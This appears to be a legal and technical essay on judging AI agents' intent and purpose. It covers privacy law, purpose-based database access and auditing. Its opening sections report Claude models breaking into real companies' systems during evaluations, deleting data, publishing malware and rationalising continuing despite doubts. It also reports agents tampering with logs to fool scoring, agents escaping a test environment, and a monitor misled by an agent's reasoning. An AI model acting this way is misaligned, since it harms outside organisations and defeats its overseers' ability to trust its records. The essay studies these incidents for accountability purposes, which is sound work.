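After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), about three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, the earliest in April. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January. The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which the task is to break into a machine and retrieve secret information. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration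 error had left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems they were allowed to attack.

| Claude model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Entered a company's application, downloaded user records and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
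| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information | Part of the exercise |

The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abandon it. Another configuration error prevented it from stopping, and it tried to give up seven more times. Who is liable for incidents like these is unsettled, as Stan (2026) reports in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*

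### What a mistaken belief changes

Someone who takes another person's umbrella, thinking it is his own, intends to take that umbrella but doesn't intend to take someone else's property. If Mythos 5 believed that everything around it was simulated, it was in a similar position. It intended to publish the software as a means of completing the exercise. The 15 installations on outside systems were side effects, since it was waiting for its fictional target to install the software. Using login details from one of those systems to enter a database was also a means. But it would not have intended to enter a *real* company's database, because it did not think a real company was involved. Nor would it have obliquely intended this, because it did not expect it to happen.

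A person who acts on a mistaken belief can still be reckless, if they consciously took an unjustified risk that the belief was wrong, or negligent, if a reasonable person would have checked it. The attribution therefore depends on what the agent believed, how confident it was, and whether the belief affected what it did.

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude "believed" the systems were part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. It now thinks the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue.

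Mythos 5's record contains evidence on both sides. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be an attack and not acceptable, but then decided that it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the original model clearly did so in its reasoning for about 1%. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but the gap may not all be due to bias, because the copies had not read Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet access, which gave the original model a good reason to expect a simulation.

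Anthropic tested this more directly by restarting the run from a chosen point with edited evidence. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the software, Anthropic strengthened the signs that the system was real. The share of runs in which the model's reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went on to act in about 45% of runs either way. When Anthropic inserted an unambiguous line saying that the system was on the public internet, the model never published the software by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

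So the belief that Mythos 5 wrote down does not fully explain what it did. It kept going when it seriously doubted that it was in a simulation, but mostly stopped when it was certain that it was not. In a person, that would suggest recklessness more than an aim to harm a real company. The position of the decisive line may also have helped stop the model, because the line was in the latest result it had read. Anthropic found that a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it came last in the conversation, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

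American criminal law sometimes treats people as knowing a fact if they thought it highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its environment was real, and on five occasions it noted that its next step would work either way. But when Anthropic asked it at one point how likely its target was to be real, it answered 5%, and it lowered this to 1–2% or less when asked why it was continuing. If those answers were honest, the doctrine doesn't apply. There is some reason to doubt them, because the model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told the question was private, compared with 13% otherwise.

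Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In follow-up questions, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. Anthropic tested each belief separately.

| Change to the evidence | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
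| An explicit note to the model prohibiting access | 0% |

When the notice was on the company's system, almost all the remaining activity was reading pages or data. These results support the model's recorded explanation that it continued because it thought it had permission. Where lack of authorisation is part of an offence, that belief could matter more than whether the model thought the company was real. The belief was also careless. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company, the model conceded every time that it had none.

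Anthropic edited the internal research model's reasoning. When Anthropic restarted the model near the point where it had originally stopped, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It backed off in every run when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and in none when the statement called the situation a simulation. Written reasoning can therefore strongly influence actions, but a sentence that researchers insert may have more effect than one the model would have written itself.

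A false belief can change what an agent intends, regardless of who caused it. If the hospital's instructions wrongly described the coding company as a hospital department, the agent might intend to send it the psychiatric pages without intending to disclose them to outsiders. The hospital would have caused the mistake, which matters when deciding who should answer for it.

### Reading internal activity

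If a written record may be incomplete, investigators can try to examine the model's activations, the large sets of numbers it computes while processing text. Anthropic reports finding a kind of internal workspace in Claude that holds thoughts missing from its output, and has trained Claude to translate activations into readable text.

Anthropic used two such tools on the incidents. A natural language autoencoder describes in a paragraph what a set of activations seems to represent. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word, such as "perhaps".

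Mythos 5 explicitly described its environment as simulated at 234 points in its run. At 44 of these points (19%), the autoencoder's description suggested that the environment was real, although nothing in the nearby text did. The template lens showed signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control text. Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggestive that the model had doubts it did not write down.

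Nobody knows how often the autoencoder would give the same description of a model with no doubts, so the 19% is hard to interpret. If, for example, it did so 15% of the time, and the investigator started with even odds that the model had doubts at a given point, one such description would raise the probability only to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.15), or about 56%. Anthropic warns that autoencoders can make things up. To measure how often they do, researchers would need cases in which they already knew from other evidence what the model believed.

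The tools also reported that Mythos 5 was justifying its conduct to itself in 103 of 2,430 answers, about 4%. Anthropic counted an answer only if the signal appeared in at least three of five repeated readings, which guards against a chance description but not a consistent mistake. Anthropic also gives an innocent explanation. The model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the text. For the internal research model, Anthropic found the signal in 10 of 210 answers in which the model carried on after saying it would not attack a real target, but no reliable signal in answers where it accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This comparison makes the result somewhat more convincing, though ten answers are very few.

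In the hospital case, internal evidence would be most useful for checking whether the agent ever registered that the file contained psychiatric notes. If it didn't, it could not have intended to disclose them. But finding a representation of the notes would not show that the agent sent the file because of them. To test that, investigators would need to alter or suppress the representation and see whether the agent still sent the file.

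Anthropic says that it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most in practice because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, but that experience doesn't guarantee accuracy. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the written reasoning led it to classify the activity as harmless. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A judge or jury might make the same mistake, which is a reason to look at what an agent did before reading its explanation.

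### Who holds the record and whether it survives

The hospital's access to its agent's reasoning depends on the developer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared what AI companies were offering their customers in May 2026. Anthropic could supply the reasoning in full, as a summary, or not at all, and its Fable and Mythos models omitted it by default. OpenAI supplied summaries and a count of the text used for reasoning. The hospital could learn from the count that its agent had reasoned at length, but not what it had reasoned about. Because a model writes the summary, a phrase such as "to win the claim" might be that model's interpretation and not appear in the original reasoning.

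The developer, which may itself be liable, usually holds the full record. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's premises investigating the Hugging Face incident. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they note in their report. METR, the non-profit that employs two of them, wants independent investigators to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

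Records can also be unreliable or incomplete. Greenblatt reports that the agents in the OpenAI incident tried to tamper with logs to fool the scoring system, so a log is much better evidence if the agent cannot write to it. Investigators may also miss the relevant part of a log. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, and its later search covered about 481 million transcripts.

In long runs, software may replace the earlier part of a conversation with a shorter version when the conversation becomes too long for the model, a process called compaction. This happened twice to Mythos 5. After the first compaction, it almost stopped acknowledging in follow-up answers that its actions could affect real systems. After the second, it acknowledged this about 40% of the time. Investigators therefore need both the full log and the shortened text an agent was working from to determine what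 it knew when it acted.

In US civil cases, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies if a party loses electronic records it should have preserved for litigation, because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, and the records cannot be replaced. A court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. But it can presume that the lost records were unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive the other side of them. If the hospital's logs were deleted under a routine schedule, the patient might struggle to prove that intent.

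### Reruns and admissibility

Rerunning an agent is a poor substitute for a lost record. The internal research model stopped its attack in the original run, but did so in only 5.5% of reruns from the same point. If reruns were independent, about a third of sets of twenty would contain no such outcome. Failing to reproduce an act therefore doesn't show that the log is false. Reproducing it shows what the agent tends to do, but not why it did it in the original run. Sometimes a rerun is impossible. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the Hugging Face activity, and the outside investigators could not query it.

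A party that offers a log as evidence in a US federal court has to show that the log is what the party claims. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, one way is to describe the system that produced the log and show that it gives accurate results. The hearsay rule, which restricts the use of statements made outside court, covers statements by people, so purely machine-generated output generally falls outside it. That makes a reasoning record easier to admit but removes a safeguard, since nobody can cross-examine the model as it was when it acted.

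Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would address part of this gap. The federal judiciary published a draft in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. On the usual timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027. As drafted, it would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness and the same evidence would count as expert testimony if a human witness gave it. The evidence would have to meet Rule 702's tests for expert testimony, which include sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

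An autoencoder's description of what an agent believed would probably count as expert evidence, whereas a log entry showing that the agent sent a file at a certain time probably would not. Judges assessing expert methods often ask for a known error rate, and nobody has established one for using autoencoders to identify the beliefs behind a particular act.

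## Purpose limits in privacy law and databases

A privacy regulator could judge the hospital's disclosure without deciding what the agent intended, because the purpose that matters in privacy law is usually the organisation's. But someone still has to connect that purpose to each page the agent opens.

### Treatment, payment and operations

The main US rules on medical records come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). They generally forbid a hospital to use or disclose a patient's information unless the rules permit it or the patient authorises it. One broad permission, in the eCFR's *Uses and disclosures to carry out treatment, payment, or health care operations*, covers the three purposes in its title. ("Operations" means running the organisation, such as reviewing the quality of care.) A hospital may use records for its own payment activities, so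 the agent had a permitted purpose for opening the patient's record. The coding company is probably what HIPAA calls a business associate, a contractor that handles patient information for a hospital, so the same purpose could cover sending the company a file.

HIPAA requires the patient's authorisation for most uses of psychotherapy notes, even for payment. But the term covers only notes that a therapist keeps separate from the rest of the record. The agent found the pages about depression in the ordinary record, so they probably don't count as psychotherapy notes.

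Even for a permitted purpose, the hospital must make "reasonable efforts" to limit the information to the minimum necessary, according to the text reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. The National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics (2016), which advises the US government, explains that people care how much of their data an organisation shares, as well as whether it shares any. The committee lists six exceptions to the requirement, including one for providers who are treating the patient, so a surgeon preparing to operate could receive the full twenty-year record. For a billing dispute, the hospital would need a specific justification for using an entire record, as the Network for Public Health Law's *The HIPAA Minimum Necessary Rule in the Age of Data Modernization* (2025) notes.

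The hospital would struggle to justify opening twenty years of records to check one billing code. It might be able to justify sending the psychiatric pages if the company needed them to show that the patient was fit for surgery, but not if they were merely in the same file. Neither conclusion depends on the agent's aim, because the standard compares the data with the hospital's purpose and considers how hard the hospital tried to limit the data.

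The HIPAA rules in the eCFR also require a hospital to identify which members of its workforce need patient information and which categories of information each group needs. An AI agent is not a member of the workforce in any ordinary sense. The hospital could give it the same access as the claims clerks, but the agent could read twenty years of records for each claim, which clerks rarely have time to do.

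### Compatible purposes

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, lets organisations choose their purposes for using personal data, within limits. Under Article 5(1)(b), they must collect the data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Archiving in the public interest, research and statistics count as compatible, subject to safeguards.

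For other new purposes, unless the person consents or a suitable law provides for the new use, Article 6(4) of the GDPR requires the organisation to consider, among other things:

1. any link between the original purpose and the new one
2. the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the person
3. the nature of the data, especially whether it belongs to a sensitive category such as health
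4. the possible consequences for the person
5. safeguards such as encryption

Suppose a European hospital recorded notes about a patient's depression to treat it, then used them in a dispute over a knee operation. The purposes have little in common, the patient confided in a clinician, the data is sensitive, and disclosure could be harmful. The hospital might reply that this was not a new purpose because it had always told patients it would use their records for billing. It would still have to satisfy the separate principle of data minimisation, which limits data to what is necessary for the purpose.

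In 2025, Parliament added a British version of the compatibility test to the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). Its five factors are similar to the original's, but it also lists uses that automatically count as compatible, including processing data to ensure or demonstrate compliance with data protection principles. That should help a hospital that needs to reread patients' records to check what its agent did with them.

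### Permitted and forbidden purposes

HIPAA allows health information to be used only for listed purposes, such as payment. Other rules forbid only a particular purpose. HIPAA also has a rule of this kind, which bars most health insurers from using genetic information for underwriting, meaning decisions about whom to insure and at what price.

When an agent acts without any clear aim, the outcome depends on whether the law lists permitted purposes or prohibits a particular one. Under a list of permitted purposes, the organisation must point to a listed purpose. A hospital cannot do so if its agent opens a record out of habit, for no purpose connected with treatment, payment or operations. Under a prohibition, somebody has to show that the forbidden purpose was present. An insurer's agent that opens a genetic test by accident, and does not use the result in any decision, has not used it for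 underwriting.

An agent can also open a record once and use it for two purposes. An insurer's agent might open a genetic test result to pay for treatment and then use it to set the patient's next premium. The legitimate reason for opening the result would not excuse the second use.

The GDPR falls between these approaches. The organisation writes its own list of purposes, but the compatibility test allows some uses that are not on it.

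### Whose purpose counts

The GDPR's opening chapter, *General provisions*, defines the controller as the person or body that, alone or with others, determines the purposes and means of processing. In the hospital case, the controller is the hospital. The clerk works on its behalf, and the agent is not a person or a body.

In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, says that an agent is a means of processing data, never a purpose in itself, and that the controller decides how much autonomy to give it. The AEPD suggests starting the analysis by imagining that people did the same work. An agent that books a trip after finding it in an employee's calendar raises the same basic questions about purpose and necessity as an office assistant who does so. The organisation should then look at what the agent changes,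 such as extra recipients, more data or new purposes.

Comparing an agent to an employee also helps to classify the companies that receive data. When a health facility's agent automatically sends an insurer information about medical expenses, the AEPD treats both organisations as controllers, as it would if an employee had sent it. A company that only carries out work for the controller is a processor. The coding company would be a processor while it checked the hospital's codes, but if it kept the psychiatric pages to train its own software, it would probably become a controller for that use because it would be pursuing its own purpose.

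The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) reaches a similar conclusion about responsibility in a 2026 report on agentic AI. Its privacy chapter, *Data protection and privacy risks*, predicts that agents will not be conscious or have intent within the next two to five years. The chapter gives no argument for this, and on Dennett's undemanding account some agents may already have aims. But the ICO's legal conclusion does not depend on this prediction. Organisations remain responsible for what happens to the data, even when they cannot fully control an agent, because they decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept.

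Ana Beduschi, a professor at the University of Exeter, also argues that agents are tools, not controllers. In *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds*, the university's summary of research she published in 2026, she adds that agents may still shape how data is processed by choosing methods and the order of tasks. She considers the GDPR an appropriate baseline but wants organisations to supplement it with audits, impact assessments and oversight that can stop an agent while it is working.

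Beduschi's point is in some tension with the definition of a controller, which covers means as well as purposes. European regulators distinguish essential means, such as which data to use and who may receive it, from technical details that a controller can leave to others. The hospital's agent chose which pages to send. If an outside firm had made such choices for itself, it might have become a controller. An AI agent cannot be a controller, so the hospital remains responsible for the choice, even though nobody there made it.

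Purpose limits are harder to apply when an agent uses outside services. Navaie, in *From Rights to Runtime*, recommends recording who is the controller and who is the processor at each stage of an agent's work, because these roles can change as data moves between companies. A contract signed before the agent started might not mention a service that it chose halfway through.

### When the agent chooses its own steps

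An agent can choose its own steps without changing the purpose for which data is used. A clerk settling a claim also decides which pages to read and whom to ask, and these choices do not give the hospital a new purpose. If the agent read the surgeon's notes to check the billing code, the purpose was still to settle the claim. But if it stored the pages about depression to help predict which patients' claims insurers would dispute, the hospital would have to justify a new use.

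The ICO warns that agents may look for new personal information without a person's knowledge, or reuse information that an organisation collected for another purpose. The AEPD points out that a controller must tell people about a new purpose before using their data for it. The hospital could not do that if it discovered the new purpose only by reading the agent's log.

The National Law Review's *When 'Agentic AI' Meets Data Protection Laws* (2026) argues that such behaviour makes purpose limits meaningless. In one example, an agent browsing the web to assess the mood of a regional market decides as it goes which forums to read, so the organisation cannot know in advance whether the agent will collect personal data. In another, an agent with access to a fitness tracker starts by counting steps and later infers that the user has a heart condition or burnout. The article says that an agent cannot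 pause mid-task to assess whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one.

This argument is too quick, because unpredictable steps do not imply unpredictable purposes. The hospital could not have listed every page its agent would open, but it could have stated what the pages were for and compared each request with that purpose. There is also no technical reason why an agent can't pause, since software outside the model can hold a request until a check is complete. Navaie proposes doing this before any data leaves the organisation. It is less clear whether software can assess compatibility well, because several of the factors in Article 6(4) require judgement.

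The fitness tracker is a better example for the article's case. The agent already has the data it needs to infer a heart condition, so a check on data requests would miss the change of purpose.

Osmond and Jego (2026) argue almost the opposite in *Mind the Gap*. In reply to the ICO's concern that an agent's purposes might be too wide, they say the agent's instructions and tools strictly limit its purpose. If it reads more personal data than necessary, then, the developer has failed to restrict its access. On this view, the hospital's problem began when somebody connected the agent to complete patient records.

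They are right that access is often a human choice, and restricting the agent to documents about the knee operation would have prevented this disclosure. But the ICO warns in its chapter that *organisations* may define purposes too broadly in order to cover everything an agent might do, not that agents spontaneously widen their purposes. It also says that organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. They and the ICO largely agree on these points.

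Osmond and Jego also overstate how tightly instructions and tools limit an agent. The agents in the Hugging Face incident escaped their test environment. Even without a breach, an agent can use the same permissions for different purposes. An agent that handles disputes about fitness for surgery may need to read psychiatric notes and send files to outsiders. Those permissions would also let it send psychiatric notes in a dispute about a billing code.

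Declaring a broad purpose would not solve the hospital's problem either. If the agent's stated purpose were "managing patients' affairs", nearly every page in the record could be relevant, and the requirement to use only necessary data would exclude very little. A narrower purpose such as "resolving disputes about billing codes" lets a reviewer judge whether each page was necessary and gives a database a label it can check.

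### A database that checks purposes

Ordinary access control depends on who is asking and what they want to do, while privacy policies are usually about what the data is for. To connect the two, *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2004) proposes a model that attaches purposes to both the data and each request.

The purposes form a tree, with general ones at the top and more specific ones below. The hospital's might look like this:

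- General
  - Treatment
  - Payment
    - Billing
    - Disputes
      - Coding
      - Fitness for surgery
  - Marketing

Each piece of data has a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited ones. Byun and colleagues call the two sets together the data's "intended purpose". This is a label on the data and doesn't describe anyone's state of mind. Each request has an access purpose, which is a single purpose from the tree.

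Allowing a purpose also allows every purpose below it in the hierarchy, while prohibiting a purpose also prohibits every purpose above or below it. The system grants a request only if its purpose is allowed and not prohibited under these rules, so a prohibition always overrides a permission.

Suppose the hospital allows psychiatric notes for Treatment and Payment but prohibits them for Coding. The expanded sets are:

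- allowed: Treatment, Payment, Billing, Disputes, Coding, Fitness for surgery
- prohibited: Coding, Disputes, Payment, General

That leaves Treatment, Billing and Fitness for surgery. Prohibiting the purposes above Coding stops an agent working on a coding dispute from getting access to the notes by giving a vaguer reason, such as Payment.

Suppose also that the hospital allows surgeon's notes to be used for Treatment and Payment but prohibits their use for Marketing. The results then differ between the two kinds of notes.

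| Access purpose | Surgeon's notes | Psychiatric notes |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Granted | Refused |
| Payment | Granted | Refused |
| Fitness for surgery | Granted | Granted |
| Marketing | Refused | Refused |

Byun and colleagues extend the database's query language so that a request can include its purpose. To work on the knee claim, the agent might send this query:

`SELECT document FROM records WHERE patient = 1001 FOR coding`

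If each document is a separate row with its own label, the system adds the compliance check to the query's conditions. When the agent asks for the whole record, the system returns the surgeon's notes but leaves out the psychiatric notes because Coding is in their prohibited set. Nobody has to guess what the agent intended for the system to apply this limit.

The result depends on how the hospital organises its labels. Byun and colleagues allow a label to cover a table, column, row or single cell. If surgeon's notes and psychiatric notes were in separate columns with column labels, a query for both would fail completely, and the agent would have to request the surgeon's notes alone. Finer labels give more control but take more storage, so Byun and colleagues recommend finer labels mainly for data where individuals can choose which uses to allow.

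Passing the check also doesn't show that a document is necessary. The patient's record might include surgeon's notes from an unrelated operation fifteen years ago. Those notes would have the same label as the notes on the knee, so the agent would receive them too. The hospital would need narrower labels or another condition in the query to meet HIPAA's minimum-necessary standard.

### Trusting the label

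The calculation starts from the words "FOR coding", which somebody has to supply. Byun and colleagues describe three ways to do this in their 2004 paper. Users can state their purpose, which is simple but, as the paper acknowledges, "requires complete trust on the users". An administrator can assign a fixed purpose to each program, but this does not suit complex programs that use data for several purposes, as many AI agents do. The system can also infer the purpose from context. If an employee in the shipping department uses a shipping program to look up an address during business hours, the purpose is probably shipping.

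*Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) added a check on stated purposes. Administrators authorise roles to use particular purposes and can attach conditions. In the paper's example, marketing staff can use the purpose "Service-Update" only if their job includes sending updates, and only between 9 am and 5 pm. *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles* (Kabir, Wang and Bertino, 2011) proposed a model that also allows access to some data only under certain conditions, and verifies the access purpose from information about the user and the context.

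The 2005 check establishes whether a user is *allowed* to state a purpose, not whether the statement is true. An authorisation for a purpose also covers everything below it in the tree. If the hospital authorises its agent for Disputes, the agent can state either Coding or Fitness for surgery. It could therefore send the same query with a different ending:

`SELECT document FROM records WHERE patient = 1001 FOR fitness_for_surgery`

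The system would now release the psychiatric notes, although the insurer had disputed only the billing code. The database would treat the request the same way whether the agent chose the false label to get the notes, misunderstood the dispute or followed a planted instruction.

The hospital could prevent this particular mistake by not letting the agent choose the label. When the clerk opens a coding dispute, the software could attach Coding to every request the agent makes for that claim. If the clerk had classified the dispute correctly, the label would show why the hospital had assigned the work, but not why the agent requested a particular page. To learn that, the hospital would have to infer the purpose from a log afterwards or examine the agent's actions while it worked.

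Even a truthful label controls only the release of data. Byun and colleagues explicitly do not address where information goes after the database releases it. The agent could read the psychiatric notes in the morning for a genuine dispute about the patient's fitness for surgery, keep them in its memory, and attach them to a coding file in the afternoon without querying the database again.

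## Auditing whether an action was for a permitted purpose

A database label such as "coding" records the purpose somebody declared for a request. To find out whether the declaration was true, an auditor has to compare what the agent did with what the purpose called for. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) proposed a way to do this, based on the definition that an action is for a purpose if someone chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose.

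### The doctor and the X-ray

Their main example is a hospital doctor who also owns a private practice with a new technique for finding bone damage in X-rays. The doctor X-rays a patient and sends the image and the patient's record to the practice. The hospital allows such referrals only for treatment. The doctor says he needed a diagnosis, but the practice also profits from the referral.

Requiring the referral to be necessary would be too strict. If the doctor could have ordered an MRI scan instead, neither was necessary, but whichever he chose would be for diagnosis. The referral doesn't have to succeed either, because even if the practice's test finds nothing, he sent the X-ray to get a diagnosis.

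Tschantz and colleagues ask instead whether the referral added anything to the doctor's plan. The referral was redundant if the doctor could have left it out, done everything else the same and reached an equally good diagnosis. Sending an X-ray is therefore redundant if the image already shows the problem and a second opinion wouldn't improve the diagnosis, but not if the image is unclear.

In a 2012 paper, *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, the same authors tested whether people use the word "purpose" in this way. They analysed 187 responses from participants recruited online. Each participant read four versions of a story in which a hospital case worker shares a patient's record with an outside specialist. The hospital's policy allowed this only for treating the patient. The versions differed in what the case worker was planning and in whether the specialist's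 treatment worked.

| Case worker's only goal | Treatment worked? | "Obeyed the policy" | "Did not obey" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | Yes | 97% | 2% |
| Treat the patient | No | 95% | 4% |
| Cut the hospital's costs | Yes | 24% | 71% |
| Cut the hospital's costs | No | 17% | 79% |

Participants gave the plan far more weight than the result. But every version stated the case worker's goal outright, information that real auditors don't have. The paper acknowledges that stating the goal may have prompted participants to think about plans.

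### Turning a purpose into a reward

To apply the definition to a log, the auditor builds a Markov decision process, the kind of model that Cano Córdoba and colleagues used to analyse a car crash. Each possible situation in the model is called a state. The auditor then gives each action in each state a reward, a number for how much it serves the purpose. If the purpose is treatment, a diagnosis might get a reward of 12 and every other action 0. If the purpose is profit, each referral might get 9.

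A plan specifies one action for every state. Its value in state *s*, where it prescribes action *a*, is

*V*(*s*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *V*(*s*′)

Here *r* is the reward, *P* is the probability of moving to state *s*′, and the sum is over every possible next state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards worth less. An action can be for the purpose only if it belongs to a plan with the highest possible value.

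With γ = 0.9, diagnosing from a clear X-ray is worth 12. Sending the X-ray away first delays the diagnosis by one step and reduces its value to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so no optimal plan for treatment does that.

Discounting does not catch pointless actions that come after the last reward. Once the doctor has made the diagnosis, sending the record to his practice earns 0, and so does stopping, so both plans are optimal. Tschantz and colleagues therefore added a rule that rejects an optimal plan if another optimal plan has the same actions but ends sooner.

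### Opening the patient's record

In the hospital case, suppose a settled claim is worth 1 and γ is 0.95. Resubmitting the claim immediately has a 0.6 chance of settlement, so its value is 0.6. Opening the patient's record first subtracts 0.05 from the value but raises the chance to 0.9. That plan is worth −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.805, which is higher than 0.6, so opening the record fits the purpose of payment.

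Now suppose the record makes no difference to the claim and opening it carries no penalty. If delay didn't matter, opening the record and skipping it would both be worth 0.6, and a test that required only an optimal plan would allow the access. A rule against redundant actions excludes it, because the agent could do just as well without the record. In the formal model, discounting already rules it out, since opening the record first is worth only 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. The redundancy rule is needed if the agent opens the record after the insurer has settled, because the access then delays nothing.

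The theory is less helpful for judging how much of the record the agent opened. Suppose the agent could have opened only the surgeon's notes, at the same cost and with the same 0.9 chance of settlement. Both plans would be worth 0.805, and opening all twenty years of the record would pass, because the redundancy rule removes unnecessary actions but not unnecessary pages within one action. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, a 2013 paper by the same authors, says that purpose restrictions do not require an organisation to use as little information as possible. HIPAA's minimum-necessary standard does limit the amount, so the hospital would need to check that separately.

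### The audit algorithm

The 2012 algorithm takes a model of the agent's surroundings, with the purpose as its reward, and a log of states and actions. It then works as follows:

1. Check that the log is possible. Each state must be able to follow from the one before, and the agent must have done the same thing whenever it was in the same state.
2. Calculate the highest value that any plan could achieve from each state.
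3. For each logged action, calculate the value of taking it and then acting optimally. If this is below the highest value for that state, the action was suboptimal.
4. If the value is zero or less and the action was not stopping, the action was redundant.
5. If no action fails, report that the log is consistent with the purpose.

If any check fails, the agent was not following a non-redundant optimal plan for that purpose. Failing a check for payment counts as a violation if the rule allows access only for payment, but failing a check for marketing counts as compliance if the rule forbids access for marketing.

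An audit can rule out a permitted purpose, but it cannot confirm one. A doctor who sends an unclear X-ray to his own practice may want a diagnosis or a fee, and the log up to that point is the same either way. Tschantz and colleagues say that he has "tenable deniability". They consider it practically impossible to prove compliance, but take some comfort that such a doctor is at least doing the right things, even if for the wrong reasons.

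The claim that the doctor's entire strategy could be the same for either purpose is too strong. In the paper's model, a doctor who wanted only the fee would send clear X-rays as well as unclear ones. An auditor could not detect this from one log with an unclear X-ray, but might after seeing how the doctor handled a clear one.

The audit also needs a good log. If the log is incomplete, the auditor has to consider every sequence of events that could have produced it, and can report a violation only if none of them fits the purpose. Many different sequences could have produced the two entries in the hospital's log. *Auditable Agents* (2026) says that most deployed agent systems do not yet let anyone answer an auditor's questions with confidence. Its conditions for a defensible audit include being able to recover what the agent did and trusting that nobody has altered the evidence.

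Building the model is harder still, because somebody has to supply figures such as 0.6 and 0.9. The calculation can also be slow. In Tschantz and colleagues' tests, one audit of a model with 16,250 states took about 4 to 70 minutes on a laptop, and a realistic hospital model could have many more states.

An organisation can also write rules in advance by using the algorithm to audit invented logs. In one test, a doctor could either read the record of someone who might become a patient or study general medical literature. When the potential patient had a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeking treatment, reading the record typically counted as being for treatment only if it improved care about 9,700 times as much as studying did. A hospital could turn this into a simple rule against reading the records of people unlikely to become patients.

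### Purpose as a workflow

Another approach defines a purpose as a workflow, a set of tasks with rules about their order, rather than using rewards and probabilities. *Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows* (Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard, 2009) proposed using workflows to enforce purpose limits. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise, 2015) developed a version that checks each request before allowing it.

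Their example is a company that finds jobs for students. An employee interviews a student, who decides whether to share academic transcripts. The company then retrieves the student's work history and, if the student agreed, the transcripts. A second employee searches for jobs, and the interviewer presents them to the student. In this system, an action is for the purpose of job hunting if it is a step in that workflow.

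Before each step, the system checks that the employee has permission, that the student has agreed to release the data for this purpose, and that the workflow can still be completed. If Bob is the only employee with permission to do any of the company's tasks, the system refuses even his first interview, because someone else would have to search for the jobs and nobody else can. This prevents Bob from collecting data for a purpose the company could never achieve. But the system has to check whether the workflow can be completed for every request, and in the worst case the time required grows exponentially with the size of the workflow and its constraints.

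The hospital's workflow for a coding dispute might be to read the claim, read the surgeon's notes from that operation, send those notes to the coding company and resubmit the claim. Opening the psychiatric notes is not one of these steps, so the system would refuse to allow it without anyone estimating the chance of settlement. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a system that similarly checks an AI agent's tool calls against a graph of planned steps.

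Workflows suit routine tasks better than unusual ones. If the insurer asked an unexpected question, a fixed workflow could block a good way to answer it. Completing a workflow also doesn't show why someone acted, since the doctor could follow every step of a referral procedure just to collect the fee.

### When the agent plans badly

The planning theory treats a suboptimal action as evidence that the agent had a different purpose. Tschantz and colleagues recognised that this standard is too high for people, who often fail to find the best plan. Their 2013 paper lists four possible reasons an agent failed an audit: it was pursuing another purpose, used information it should have ignored, had a different model of its surroundings, or failed to find the best plan.

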